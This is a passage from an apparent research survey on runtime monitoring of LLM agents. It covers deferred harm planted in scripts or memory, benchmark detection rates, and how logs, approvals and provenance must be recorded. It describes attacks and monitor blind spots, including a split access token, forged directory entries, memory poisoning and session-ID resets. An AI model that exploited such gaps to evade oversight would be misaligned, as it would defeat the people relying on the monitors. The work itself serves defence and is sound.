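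A and B are an extreme case because their traces are identical. More often, the full traces differ, but the monitor receives a version that omits the difference. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) gives an exact condition for when the omission matters.

Let H be the set of prefixes that can arise in a given deployment. For a prefix τ in H, let obs(τ) be what the monitor receives after filtering and simplification, and let b(τ) be the correct answer to the question the monitor is supposed to settle. The observation is sufficient if, for all τ and τ′ in H:

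obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′)

Ferrando proves that a function from observations to correct answers exists if and only if this condition holds. If such a function exists, equal observations get equal answers. Conversely, if the condition holds, we can define the answer for each observation w as b(τ) for some τ with obs(τ) = w, because every such τ gives the same answer.

The cleanup story fails the test if the monitor opens a new trace on Sunday. The harmful run and its twin then look the same to the monitor when f starts, but only the harmful run needs an alarm, so no exact monitor exists for that view. The monitor can tell the two runs apart if it keeps a few bits from the first session.

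Ferrando's examples show how easily a designer can omit details that a monitor needs to tell cases apart. Without a task identifier, an approval for one task can look like an approval for another. If a rule requires an approval within the last six events, filtering out routine diagnostic events before counting can make an old approval look recent.

Whether a monitor's view is sufficient also depends on the question. A gate that only has to identify bad prefixes needs less information than a monitor that must also tell "satisfied" from "undecided". Sufficiency depends on H too, and therefore on the assumptions behind it. If the scheduler accepted only approved scripts and then locked them against changes, the harmful Sunday trace could not arise. The monitor would then need only one answer, for the remaining trace, so the same poor view would be enough.

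When the condition fails, a gate can still prevent the harm by refusing every request that might be unsafe, but it will also block some harmless requests. Ferrando notes that this doesn't recover the lost distinction. In the Sunday example, a cautious gate would block the twin every time.

The condition is only about what information the trace contains, so a trace can meet it even if no monitor can compute the answer. Suppose the trace contains the full text of the script f and a description of everything f will read when it runs. That information determines whether f will delete the backups. But Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no program can compute the correct answer for every possible script. A practical monitor can analyse simple scripts, but it has to treat the rest as suspect or let them pass.

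Ferrando's b assigns an answer to each full prefix. A and B have the same full prefix, so no such b can separate them. Separating them would require a record of something that differs between the agents, such as their instructions, the contents of their memory files, or the model's internal parameters.

### Does planting always leave evidence?

One reply to the identical-traces argument is that real deferred harm needs preparation, and preparation leaves evidence. This is true in the cleanup story, where the harmful lines enter f at e2 and a trace that records each call's arguments contains them. The twin's script has different lines, so the two traces differ from e2 onwards, and anyone who reads both scripts can tell which one deletes backups.

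The reply becomes weaker when another program does the writing, as in assistants where a separate memory manager decides what to store. The planting step is then an event that happens but that the monitor does not receive. Bollig's notes treat this as a problem of diagnosis, which asks whether an observer will eventually know that a hidden fault has occurred. His examples carry over to a hidden memory write:

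- The write leaves a gap in the log that never appears otherwise. The monitor can infer the write at once.
- A visible symptom always follows two steps later. The monitor learns of the write with a short delay.
- A symptom always follows, but after any number of steps. The monitor will learn of the write, and nobody can say when.
- No symptom follows, and the log looks the same with or without the write. The monitor never learns of it.

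Bollig calls a system diagnosable if the observer always finds out eventually, so the third case qualifies. That standard is too weak for deferred harm, because the first visible symptom may be the deletion itself.

A monitor can also miss evidence that is in the trace. OpenAI's model disguised an access token by splitting it into two fragments. Both fragments were in its calls, but a filter looking for whole tokens would have found neither. The trace was sufficient in Ferrando's sense, so the fault would have been in the filter's predicate.

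The reply fails completely when there is no planting step. A behaviour trained into the model was there before the first event, and it persists across sessions without the agent writing anything down. An agent may also form its plan only when the trigger arrives. In both cases plant is never true, so D stays false even after the agent deletes the backups, and a monitor that looks for a planting step followed by harm will miss the harm. The deletion is still an event, so a monitor can check a rule that requires the user's approval for every deletion of backups. That rule applies to A and B alike, and the monitor can check it from the past alone, without judging what either agent would do.

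## How well do monitors detect harm in agent runs?

Kekatos and colleagues wrote a small set of rules that require approval before risky actions, and measured how well the rules detect attacks. They replayed other researchers' recorded runs through MonPoly, the first-order monitor. Replay lets researchers test every rule on the same behaviour, but it can't show what an agent would have done after being blocked.

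### Five general rules

The recordings came from STAC, AgentDojo and R-Judge. AgentDojo is a benchmark for prompt injection, and its records show whether each attack succeeded. R-Judge is a set of 571 agent records, 301 labeled "unsafe" and 270 labeled "safe".

Each of the five rules forbids one kind of action unless an approval came earlier in the trace:

- destroying something, for example by deleting or cancelling it;
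- switching off a protection;
- committing money;
- sending or sharing data;
- changing a configuration or operating a device.

The rule for destructive actions is G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a)), and the other rules have the same form. Software classifies each call by words in the tool's name, so a call to a tool with "delete" in its name counts as destructive, and a call to one with "confirm" counts as an approval. Kekatos and colleagues chose the words before measuring any results.

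On STAC, the monitor raised an alarm at the final, harmful call in 347 of the 483 chains, or 71.8%. DejaVu and VeriMon flagged the same 347, so a programming error in MonPoly is unlikely to explain the result. Most of the missed chains end in an action outside the five kinds, such as a calendar change or an edit to a spam filter. STAC contains only attacks, so a monitor that flagged every call would score 100%, and the result doesn't measure false alarms.

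AgentDojo includes harmless runs as well as attacks. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, 1,931 of 6,680 recorded attacks succeeded, and the rules flagged 1,354 (70.1%) of the successful attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, a benign firing rate of 29.3% (95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%). Across 22 models, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% and the benign firing rate from 16.7% to 34.8%.

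The results for GPT-4o differ a lot between AgentDojo's four settings:

| Setting | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 63.9% | 15.4% |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% |
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 62.9% | 21.7% |

The banking row suggests that the monitor simply detects payments. An AgentDojo user gives one instruction at the start and the agent then works alone, so none of the runs contains an approval. O approved(a) is therefore false at every event, and the rule "no payment without an earlier approval" becomes "no payment". Successful attacks on a banking agent usually involve a payment, but so do ordinary banking tasks. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that a list of keywords would have produced the same verdicts. STAC has almost the same limitation, since only 6 of its 483 chains contain an approval.

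The cleanup script would cause the same problem. If the agent writes f with a tool called write_file, the call counts as a configuration change because the tool's name contains "write", and the monitor raises an alarm at e2. It also raises this alarm in the harmless twin, because the user there approves the script only after the agent has written it.

Sorting tools by name also caused errors. The original list of approval words included "ack", short for "acknowledge", which also occurs in "Slack". Inviting someone to a Slack workspace therefore counted as an approval and stopped the rules from firing for the rest of the run. After Kekatos and colleagues corrected this and some related errors, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%. When they tried other ways of sorting the tools, detection ranged from 69.0% to 79.9% and the benign firing rate from 26.0% to 43.9%. The sorting that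 caught the most attacks also raised the most false alarms.

### Rules that know the task

Xiao and colleagues replayed AgentDojo runs from 22 models through their own checker, ContrAgent, using rules that track values rather than types of action. The monitor blocks a call that changes something if its target came from a tool's output rather than from the user and is not on a list of legitimate targets for the task. These rules cut the attack success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%, with 0.8% false positives.

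A fall from 18.0% to 5.3% means the monitor stopped about 71% of the attacks that would have succeeded. The general rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged almost the same share. The match may be partly luck, because the two studies used different mixes of models and attacks. The large difference between them is clearly in false alarms.

Much of that difference probably comes from the list of legitimate targets. Xiao and colleagues built it from AgentDojo's reference solutions and the starting data of each setting, so for every task the monitor had the accounts and addresses that a correct solution would use. Nobody has a reference solution for a new request from a real user, so an operator would have to get the list some other way, for example by asking the user to confirm each new payee. The 0.8% is best read as what a monitor can achieve when it is given the right targets in advance. The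 test was fair in another respect, because the team wrote these rules without using the attacks.

Xiao and colleagues also report a better result, 1.7% attack success with 0.3% false positives. The rules used for this result came from the recorded attacks and included the attackers' addresses, and the team then scored them on the same attacks. They describe this as an in-sample diagnostic, and it gives little evidence of how well the monitor would catch new attacks.

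Of the attacks ContrAgent missed without this extra knowledge, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others made it put something harmful in its reply. In the remaining 18%, the agent made a harmful call using values that were legitimate in themselves, so the monitor had no untrusted target to find.

The team also replayed recorded runs from 23 models on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks with written procedures, and checked them against rules based on those procedures. The rules caught 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs, and for 19 of the models they flagged fewer than 1% of safe runs. To test whether faulty predicates explained the misses, the researchers replaced the most influential predicate with the correct answer, but detection rose only to 75.4%. They attribute the remaining misses to violations that no rule in the library covered.

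Breaking a written rule is not always harmful, though. On τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, 97% to 99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. A monitor can correctly flag every one of these violations without detecting any harm.

### Two results on the same 571 records

Both teams also tested their monitors on R-Judge, with very different results. The five general rules flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones. ContrAgent reached an F1 score of 91.8%. F1 combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the monitor flags).

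The studies report different measures, but their figures can be converted:

| Monitor | Unsafe records flagged | Safe records flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general rules | 23.6% | 16.3% | about 34% |
| ContrAgent | 87.0% | about 3% | 91.8% |

Kekatos and colleagues attribute their low figure to the fact that most unsafe records in R-Judge are harmful because of their content, such as private information, false claims or dangerous advice. Rules about kinds of action cannot detect this. They took the result as a limit on any monitor that checks only the structure of a trace. ContrAgent's score shows that monitors with richer predicates can do much better, because they can also search for patterns in arguments, tool results and messages.

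The studies also differed in where their rules came from. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules for agents and used them unchanged on all three collections. Xiao and colleagues derived theirs from R-Judge's own taxonomy of risks, so their rules targeted the dangers that the benchmark's creators chose to include. Their result is good evidence that temporal rules can encode a known list of dangers, but weaker evidence about how such rules would perform in a new deployment, where the list would have gaps. Testing the R-Judge rules on unsafe runs from another source would show how close they come to 91.8% there.

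### Rules learned from past attacks

If nobody has a list of dangers, a program can try to learn one from recorded attacks. Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, extracted eight rules from 847 attack runs in AgentDojo's banking and workspace settings, all with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Each rule forbids a particular tool call from following a given group of calls within five steps. Zhang then ran the same attacks against eight models and applied the eight rules to each.

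Detection was 75% for DeepSeek's chat model and 69% for GPT-4o-mini, but 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang attributes the spread to how varied the attacks are. Suppose that each rule recognises one pattern of calls, and let p₁ be the share of attacks that follow the most common pattern, p₂ the share for the next most common, and so on. Then:

detection with n rules ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

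One rule can catch nearly all attacks if nearly all of them follow one pattern, but eight rules can catch at most 8% of attacks that are spread evenly over 100 patterns. Agents based on Gemini carried out the attacks in many different ways, and detection did not improve when Zhang extracted new rules from Gemini's own runs.

Zhang presents the bound as a limit on any monitor built from a finite automaton, but the proof assumes that each rule recognises only one pattern. That assumption fits the learned rules, but not a rule such as "no payment to an account that the user has not named", which covers every sequence of calls that leads to such a payment. The result is therefore an argument against monitoring with a list of known attack sequences, but not against more general temporal rules.

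The measurements also deserve some caution. Zhang reports a strong negative correlation (−0.87) between the variety of attacks and the detection rate, but it is based on only eight models. The variety score for Gemini 2.5 Flash equals the score that seven equally common groups of attacks would give, although 60% of the attacks the monitor missed belonged to no group.

The five-step limit is a separate problem for detecting deferred harm. A rule with this limit could connect writing the cleanup script to running it only if the script ran within five calls.

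### Formal and learned monitors

A learned monitor is a model trained or instructed to judge whether a text or an action is harmful. Xiao and colleagues compared ContrAgent with several learned monitors on AgentDojo's main attack, with GPT-4o as the agent. They measured only ContrAgent themselves and took the other attack success rates from published results.

| Defence | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed | Added time per call |
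|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% | – |
| ContrAgent, without knowledge of the attacks | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |
| Classifier that looks for injected text | 8.0% | 41.9% | about 50 ms |
| Language model that removes unneeded tools | 6.8% | 71.8% | about 500 ms |
| LlamaFirewall, a guardrail | 1.8% | no figure | about 100 ms |

On this benchmark, all three learned defences let fewer attacks through than ContrAgent, the formal monitor. The classifier also prevented the agent from completing many harmless tasks, but with the language model that removes tools, the agent completed as many harmless tasks as it did with ContrAgent.

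The formal monitor can run before every call because each check takes a fraction of a millisecond. It also gives the same verdict whenever it receives the same trace, whereas a language model may judge the same run differently on different days. When ContrAgent raises an alarm, it names the rule and the action that broke it. An operator who disagrees can read and change the rule, which is much harder to do with a trained model's judgement.

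Attackers can also target a learned monitor directly. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that they can optimise a text until a language model acting as judge accepts it. A temporal formula can't be manipulated this way, although the predicates it uses may be open to attack. For example, attackers can forge the history that some predicates rely on.

Learned monitors are better at judging meaning. A pattern of calls can't easily express whether an email contains medical misinformation, or whether a shell script would delete the only copy of something. ContrAgent's remaining misses on R-Judge were mostly cases like these. But language models don't always perform better. GPT-4o, for example, scored 74.4% on R-Judge, below ContrAgent and the human baseline of about 89%. AgentAuditor, which gives a Gemini model a memory of earlier cases, scored higher than ContrAgent.

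Monitors can also combine the two approaches. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, a language model labels the events and a temporal formula checks their order. On rules that extend over time, this combination detected violations better than language models judging without a formula, and small models that only labelled events matched or exceeded leading models used as judges. This may be because language models are better at judging one event than at keeping track of many. Labelling with a language model makes the results less reproducible, because the formula is deterministic but the labels may not be.

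### A learned check on what agents store

All these tests concern harm within a single run. For harm that waits in memory or skills, the most direct evidence on defences comes from the Sleeper Attack benchmark, where Li and colleagues compared three of them on four models, with 450 cases per model:

- The prompt defence adds instructions about reliability to the agent's prompt. Li and colleagues call it "Rule Defense", but it involves no monitor.
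- The guard defence uses LlamaGuard, a safety classifier, to read tool results and mark unsafe ones as untrusted.
- The runtime defence uses AgentDoG, a small guard model, to read tool results and also to check each proposed write to memory or skills. It blocks writes that it judges unsafe.

| Attack success with | All four models | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3.5-Flash | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
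| no defence | 31.8% | 33.3% | 42.4% | 14.7% | 36.9% |
| the prompt defence | 21.4% | 20.2% | 18.0% | 13.3% | 34.2% |
| the guard defence | 19.8% | 16.9% | 22.0% | 9.8% | 30.7% |
| the runtime defence | 16.4% | 15.1% | 16.9% | 11.3% | 22.2% |

The runtime defence did best overall, cutting the attack success rate by about half, from 31.8% to 16.4%. It acts at the planting step, before the stored text can influence a later session. A temporal rule can do little at that step because writing a harmful entry and writing a useful one are the same kind of event, so telling them apart requires reading and judging the entry.

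Reading the entry does not always seem to be enough, given the remaining 16.4%. One of the benchmark's attacks stores a wrong product number, which looks like any other product number. A temporal monitor could help here by keeping a record of where the number came from until the agent uses it in a deletion. The main comparison measures only attack success, so it does not show how many useful memories the check would block.

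### Harm that crosses sessions

Li and colleagues did not include a temporal-logic monitor among their defences. No published study appears to have tested one on attacks that agents store in one session and carry out in another. The existing work stops at the edge of a session, a conversation or a plan:

- The chains in STAC and the attacks in AgentDojo each take place within one session.
- Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline.
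- *SpecGuard* (2026) uses temporal formulas to detect attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules over several messages. Its traces each cover one dialogue, and each event consists of a user message and the model's reply.
- TemporalGuard, by Cohen and colleagues, uses past operators for rules about a conversation up to the current point, according to Nikolaou and colleagues.
- CaMeLoT, the system that Nikolaou and colleagues built, checks an agent's plan before any tool runs. It rejected all seven faulty versions of a plan for handling a security alert, but a plan covers only one task.

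A commercial product has a similar limit. Amazon (2026) describes temporal policies for its agent platform that evaluate each action based on the earlier actions in its sequence. The platform identifies a sequence by who is acting and by a session ID. If Sunday's activity gets a new ID, the policy starts with an empty history. The policies also cover only calls that pass through Amazon's gateway, so they would miss a cleanup script that a scheduler starts directly on the server.

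*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies attacks by the time between planting and effect. It treats monitoring within a session as suitable only for attacks that finish within that session, and recommends auditing memory across sessions to catch attacks that wait there.

Kekatos and colleagues came closest to testing a long delay, using artificial traces that differ only in the time between events. One rule lets the agent export data only if the user consented less than 24 hours earlier. MonPoly correctly accepted an export 12 hours after consent and rejected one after 48 hours. It also gave the right verdict on all 1,400 traces that the team generated for this and similar rules. Because the same people wrote the traces and the rules, this confirms that MonPoly handles time limits correctly but doesn't show how many real attacks such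 rules would catch.

A more realistic test would take fairly little work. Li and colleagues have published the runs from their benchmark, and a researcher could replay them through MonPoly just as Kekatos and colleagues replayed AgentDojo. The test would also need harmless runs in which agents store and reuse information. Without them, it would give a detection rate but no false-alarm rate, which was also the problem with STAC. A typical case in the benchmark consists of two ordinary user requests, neither of which approves a stored entry, so a rule that required approval would probably flag every write, harmful or not. A rule that followed a stored value from an outside page to a later call would better test whether temporal logic adds anything.

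## What must the record contain for a monitor to work?

A monitor can connect an outside page that an agent read with a call the agent makes days later only if its record contains both events and a detail that links them. The monitor also needs accurate predicates, because a temporal formula only combines their yes-or-no results.

### From a tool call to a predicate

An agent's software usually records a call as a tool name with arguments, for example write_file with a path and some text. Another program then reduces the call to a predicate such as write(f), which drops the text and often the time. The five general rules of Kekatos and colleagues use even less information. On STAC, their software keeps only the kind of action and the number of the attack chain, so an approval for one object also counts as approval to delete another.

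To measure how often keywords misclassify tools, Kekatos and colleagues labelled 54 tool names by hand without looking at any detection results. Of the labels the keywords assigned, 90% were correct (precision 0.90), and the keywords found 84% of the correct labels (recall 0.84). They matched all seven destructive tools but also two that weren't destructive, and they missed two of the six tools that send data out. These errors don't average out over many runs, because a misclassified tool has the wrong label every time an agent uses it.

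Correcting the labels did not make the rules more selective. On AgentDojo, the rules caught more attacks with the hand-made labels but also raised more false alarms. On STAC, the detection rate ranged from 61.7% to 73.1% across four ways of classifying the tools.

Tool names are even less useful when an agent works through a command line. Writing f, scheduling it and deleting a file can then all be calls to the same tool, so the software that prepares the events has to interpret the commands.

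### When the harm is in the meaning

About 29% of STAC's cases are harmful because of what a text says, or because the agent trusts or filters a tool's results wrongly. Predicates based only on tool names and argument fields don't capture what a text means, so they can miss such cases. Similarly, if the user replies "fine, but take out the last line first", a keyword search finds "fine" and counts an approval the user did not give.

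A language model can read such a reply and supply the predicate. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* measured how accurately six models from 2024 and 2025 did this in three simulated environments. The models labelled 98–99% of predicates correctly in a set of science experiments and 87–99% in a cooking game, but only 77–79% in a delivery-planning task. The largest models did no better than the smallest on the delivery task, perhaps because some of its rules depend on the results of earlier actions, such as whether a loading area is still free.

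The paper also tested language models' temporal reasoning by giving them the correct predicates at every step and having them judge the whole log. Their judgements did not reliably improve. In a separate test with artificial logs, smaller models began to make more mistakes when two related events were about ten steps apart. Both results favour using a formula to check the order of events, especially for deferred harm.

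However, the proof that the paper's monitor gives correct verdicts assumes that every label is correct. If each label had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a run with 50 labels would have a 64% chance of containing at least one error. Many errors would be harmless, but in the two-bit monitor for the cleanup rule, a false approval sets the approval bit to 1, and the bit stays at 1 until the agent rewrites f. A message misread as approval on Wednesday can let the script run on Sunday.

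One version of the paper's monitor restarts its rule after each violation to limit the effect of wrong labels. If one monitor covers several files without distinguishing them, this restart could make it miss deferred harm. For example, a violation involving file g on Thursday would restart the rule and erase the requirement that the user approve file f before Sunday.

Another option is to record how certain each label is. Herd, Kelly and Stolle, in *Temporal Monitoring of Agent Beliefs Under Uncertainty with Subjective LTL*, replace each yes or no with three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r observations for a statement and s against it, these are:

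belief = r/(r + s + W), disbelief = s/(r + s + W), uncertainty = W/(r + s + W)

With W at its usual value of 2 and no signs against approval, one sign that the user approved f gives a belief of 1/3, and eight signs give 0.8. An operator could require a belief of at least 0.8 before the script may run. But eight signs are stronger evidence than one only if they are independent, so the monitor should not count the same ambiguous message eight times.

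Someone still has to choose the threshold. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), which builds predicates from a neural network's internal representations, found that one threshold matched the truth best overall, while another missed fewer events. Its predicates are also hard to interpret, so an operator may not be able to tell why a predicate was true.

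### What existing benchmarks record

If an event such as an approval never happened, better labels can't add it to the record. AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals, and Kekatos and colleagues found explicit ones in only 1.2% of STAC's chains and 0.4% of R-Judge's records. None of the three collections has real timestamps or structured records of the system's state, so nobody can use them to test a rule such as "the approval must be less than a week old".

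Approvals are missing mainly because of how the tests work. An approval is a response to something the agent proposes, and AgentDojo's users never get a chance to respond. STAC's users do, and a strict search of their messages found permission in 39 chains. The permission came before the harmful step, when it could have affected a monitor's decision, in only three of them.

For comparison, the team examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a collection of customer-service tasks in which the agent must get the customer's confirmation before changing anything.

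| | AgentDojo | STAC | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| User messages per run, on average | 1.00 | 2.61 | 7.08 |
| Runs with an approval before the change or harmful step | 0% | 0.6% | 52.5% |

None of τ-bench's 26 tools is an approval tool, so a search of tool names would have found no approvals there either. Customers give approval in their own words, each time in reply to an agent message with no tool call. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't show whether a rule about approvals catches them. Kekatos and colleagues suggest combining its conversations with AgentDojo's attacks.

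Scheduled jobs make approvals harder to record because the user is usually absent when the job runs. Any approval must come earlier, and the record has to keep it until the job runs.

### Twelve fields

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every event. The table shows how they could be filled in for e5, when the scheduler runs the cleanup script, and marks the ones that matter most for deferred harm.

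| Field | Possible value at e5 | Most needed for deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Sunday, 02:00 | Yes |
| Actor | The scheduler | |
| Tool | The command line | |
| Action | Run | |
| Object | f | |
| Recipient | None | |
| Source | The job created at e3 | Yes |
| Approval ID | The approval of f, if there is one | |
| Session ID | The session that scheduled f | Yes |
| State before | A hash of f; the backups exist | Yes |
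| State after | The backups are gone | Yes |
| Trust domain | Partly from an outside page | Yes |

The agent's software can record most of these with little overhead when it makes a call, but e5 is not one of its calls. The scheduler's log might contain the time and the file name, but not the session that created the job or the origin of the script.

The state fields can also compensate for missing events. If the approval includes a hash of the file, the monitor can detect Friday's rewrite at e5 even if the rewrite event is missing. It still needs the events for the approval and the run.

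### Joining the logs

In the cleanup story, the agent's log records the writing and scheduling of f, and a chat log or approval service records the user's approval. The scheduler's log records the run, and the deletion is recorded only if the operating system logs changes to files. A monitor needs all of these records to follow the story from e1 to e6.

In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a very similar case. An attacker asks an agent to set up an hourly job, and the agent writes a script and an entry for cron, the standard Linux scheduler. An hour later, cron runs the script, which gives the attacker control of a command line. Tools that record an agent's prompts and calls capture the request but not the later run. Tools that record system activity capture the run, and some can trace the script back to the agent's process, but they can't identify the request that led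 to it.

An earlier tool, *AgentSight* (2025), combines both kinds of information by intercepting the agent's messages to the model and its system calls. According to Bao and colleagues, it would still miss this attack. It follows only the agent's processes and those they start, and it connects events partly by how close together they are in time, but cron starts the script independently an hour later.

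Someone has to build in the connection between the setup and the later action. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) recommends passing a stable identifier into every tool's process and log. For the cleanup script, the agent's software could attach the session ID to the scheduled job, and the scheduler could copy that ID into its log on Sunday. A trusted program should add the ID, because an agent that writes the job entry itself could omit or change the ID.

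AgentLoupe attaches the identifier to the file instead. When the agent writes a file, code in the operating system's kernel labels it with the exchange between agent and model that led to the write. Any process that later opens or runs the file receives the label. In the cron attack, this linked the script's network connection to the original request. In another test, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into a file, an agent in a later session read and followed it, and the labels linked the two sessions. Each new user prompt gets a new label with a link to the old one, so that separate requests don't merge into one history. AgentLoupe slowed three tasks by at most 8%. Bao and colleagues tested only these two attacks and have not measured how often the labels create false links or miss real ones.

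In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method in more runs, but on a single scenario. A script started by an agent writes a file and renames it, and an unrelated program then reads it. Their tool reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, while the agent's application log ended before the unrelated program read the file. The delay in these tests was about a minute or less. During a longer delay, a restart could erase the markers that one version of the tool attaches to files, because it keeps them in memory. If the server in the cleanup story restarted on Saturday, the monitor would have no marker on Sunday showing that the agent wrote f. Cui and colleagues suggest storing the markers on disk.

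File labels can supply the set Derived, which contains every file whose contents come from a file the agent wrote. The labels don't show what the user approved, so the harmful script and its twin have the same label. The monitor has to get the approval from another log and match it to the file.

Ferrando tested what happens when part of such a match is missing. An agent handled security incidents and could send a report only after an approval for the same incident. Approvals and reports were recorded in separate logs. Two of the eight requests to send a report were legitimate. With both logs and the incident numbers, the monitors allowed those two and blocked the other six. Without the incident numbers, an approval for one incident also allowed a report on another. When the approval monitor received only the report log, the monitors blocked both legitimate reports.

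### Missing events

Even a complete set of logs can lose individual events. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) points out that a monitor that treats an incomplete record as complete can miss violations or report false ones. For the cleanup rule, the effect depends on which event is missing:

| Missing event | Verdict when f runs |
|---|---|
| The agent fetches the page or schedules f | Correct |
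| The agent writes f for the first time, with no approval | Violation missed |
| The user approves f | False alarm |
| The agent rewrites f after the approval | Violation missed |
| f runs without approval | Violation missed |

A filter that removes one of these events has the same effect as a lost message. For example, a filter that keeps only the agent's own calls would remove the run on Sunday.

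A monitor can avoid a wrong verdict if the record marks where the gap is. Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information*, treat a gap as the set of all event sequences that could have occurred in it. Suppose the user approves f and part of Friday's record is then missing. The agent may have rewritten f during the gap, so the approval bit becomes "unknown", and so does Sunday's verdict. If the user approves f again on Saturday, the bit returns to 1 and the gap no longer affects the verdict. Bartocci (2013), in *Monitoring with uncertainty*, discusses methods that instead estimate the probability of a violation.

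"Unknown" means that the monitor is uncertain about what has already happened, which waiting may not resolve, whereas "undecided" means that future events could still change the outcome. In *Sound Distributed Runtime Verification under Incomplete Evidence*, Kekatos, Mitra and colleagues (2026) prove that some monitors need the "unknown" verdict. Their proof covers violations that consist of events from at least two machines, when an attacker can block messages and the monitor must answer by a deadline. The monitor receives the same messages whether the attacker blocks the message reporting the last event needed to show a violation or that event never happens, so any definite answer would be wrong in one of the two cases.

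The monitor therefore has to check whether any events are missing. If each machine numbers its events, a jump from 7 to 9 shows that event 8 has not arrived. But if the last event is lost, there is no jump, so each machine should also report its highest number at regular intervals, even when nothing has happened. If the reports stop, the monitor can't assume that no events occurred. For an agent, a final report at the end of each session would let the monitor check that it has the whole session before a scheduled job runs.

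In the team's test with a four-vehicle surveillance swarm, these reports took up only 24 of 364 bytes per machine in each reporting period. The monitor wrongly reported that all was well in 25 of 72 checks without them and in none of 69 checks with them, though it returned "unknown" in 26 of those 69. The machines themselves should assign the numbers, because if an intermediate server assigns them and then fails, the events it had not yet forwarded can disappear without leaving a gap in the numbering.

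### False entries in the record

Numbering the events in a record shows whether any are missing, but not whether their contents are true. In one of Ferrando's tests, a request to send a report included a claim that it had been approved. The monitor ignored the claim because it accepted approvals only from the function that grants them.

Rules about provenance are open to the same kind of deception. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that allows a payment only to an account that has already appeared in the trace as a recipient or sender. The software that prepares the trace recognises such accounts by their format, which an attacker can copy. In recorded AgentDojo runs, one planted line that looked like a directory entry made the monitor accept nearly all the attackers' payments and emails that it would otherwise have flagged.

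The repair is to trust a value only if it comes from the reply to a lookup the agent made. When the agent requests the list of past payments, the monitor records the request and accepts accounts from the reply. It ignores a planted message in the same format because that message doesn't reply to any request. This stopped every planted line in the test without changing the detection rate or the number of false alarms. The original and repaired rules performed identically on runs without planted lines, so a benchmark that doesn't attack the record can't show which one is safe.

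The repair does not help if an attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup. The rule's author also has to choose carefully which tools count as lookups. A mailbox, for example, returns genuine responses to the agent's requests, but they contain text written by strangers.

An agent's memory has the same weakness. If an attacker gets the agent to store a false account number on Wednesday, the agent really does look the number up on Sunday, and the memory really does return it. Kekatos and colleagues also propose trusting only contacts that existed before the session began, but Wednesday's entry meets that condition too. To reject the entry, the monitor would need a record that the number originally came from an outside page. The memory would have to store that source with the entry and keep it whenever the agent copies or summarises the entry.

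## How often do monitors stop harmless plans?

Even with a complete and accurate record, a monitor can flag harmless runs, because a lot of ordinary work also includes early steps that prepare for later ones.

| Ordinary plan | Early step | Later step | Harm with the same steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly report | The agent writes a script and schedules it | The script runs while the user is away | The script deletes backups |
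| Deployment | The agent prepares a script for a new software version | The script changes live servers | The script also lets an attacker in |
| Saved note | The agent stores a user's preference | A later session acts on it | The "preference" came from an attacker |
| Staged deletion | The agent moves old files to a folder | The agent empties the folder a month later | The folder holds the only copies |
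| Login | The agent fetches a password | The agent uses it to open a database | The password was meant for another task |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language model that automatically checks a coding agent's actions. Its default list of actions to block includes installing persistent scheduled jobs, deploying to live systems, mass-deleting cloud storage and searching for usable credentials. The list has exceptions, such as for standard login procedures, and the model also checks whether the user authorised the action. A rule based only on the kind of action would also block harmless cases.

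Unless the monitor's predicates examine the text of f, the user's approval is the only difference they can detect between the cleanup script and its harmless counterpart before the deletion. The cleanup rule relies on that approval, so how often it stops harmless plans depends on how often people let an agent's harmless scripts run without approving them.

### What share of alarms is true?

The five general rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of harmless runs. Excluding failed attacks, 1,354 of the 1,390 flagged runs (97%) were attacks. That share is so high because the recordings contain 1,931 successful attacks and only 123 harmless runs, whereas in ordinary use harmless runs would greatly outnumber attacks.

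Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what this imbalance does to programs that search computer logs for break-ins. Let h be the share of runs that are harmful, d the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, and b the benign firing rate. Bayes' theorem then gives:

share of alarms that are true = hd / (hd + (1 − h)b)

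At an assumed rate of one harmful run in 1,000, a million runs would include 1,000 harmful ones, and the monitor would flag 701 of them. It would also flag about 292,700 of the 999,000 harmless runs, so only about one alarm in 420 (0.24%) would come from a harmful run.

Even if the monitor caught every harmful run, only 0.34% of its alarms would be true. For half of its alarms to be true at the current detection rate of 70.1%, it would have to fire on about 0.07% of benign runs, down from 29.3%. The table shows how the share of true alarms at that detection rate depends on the assumed share of harmful runs.

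| Benign firing rate | 1 run in 100 harmful | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
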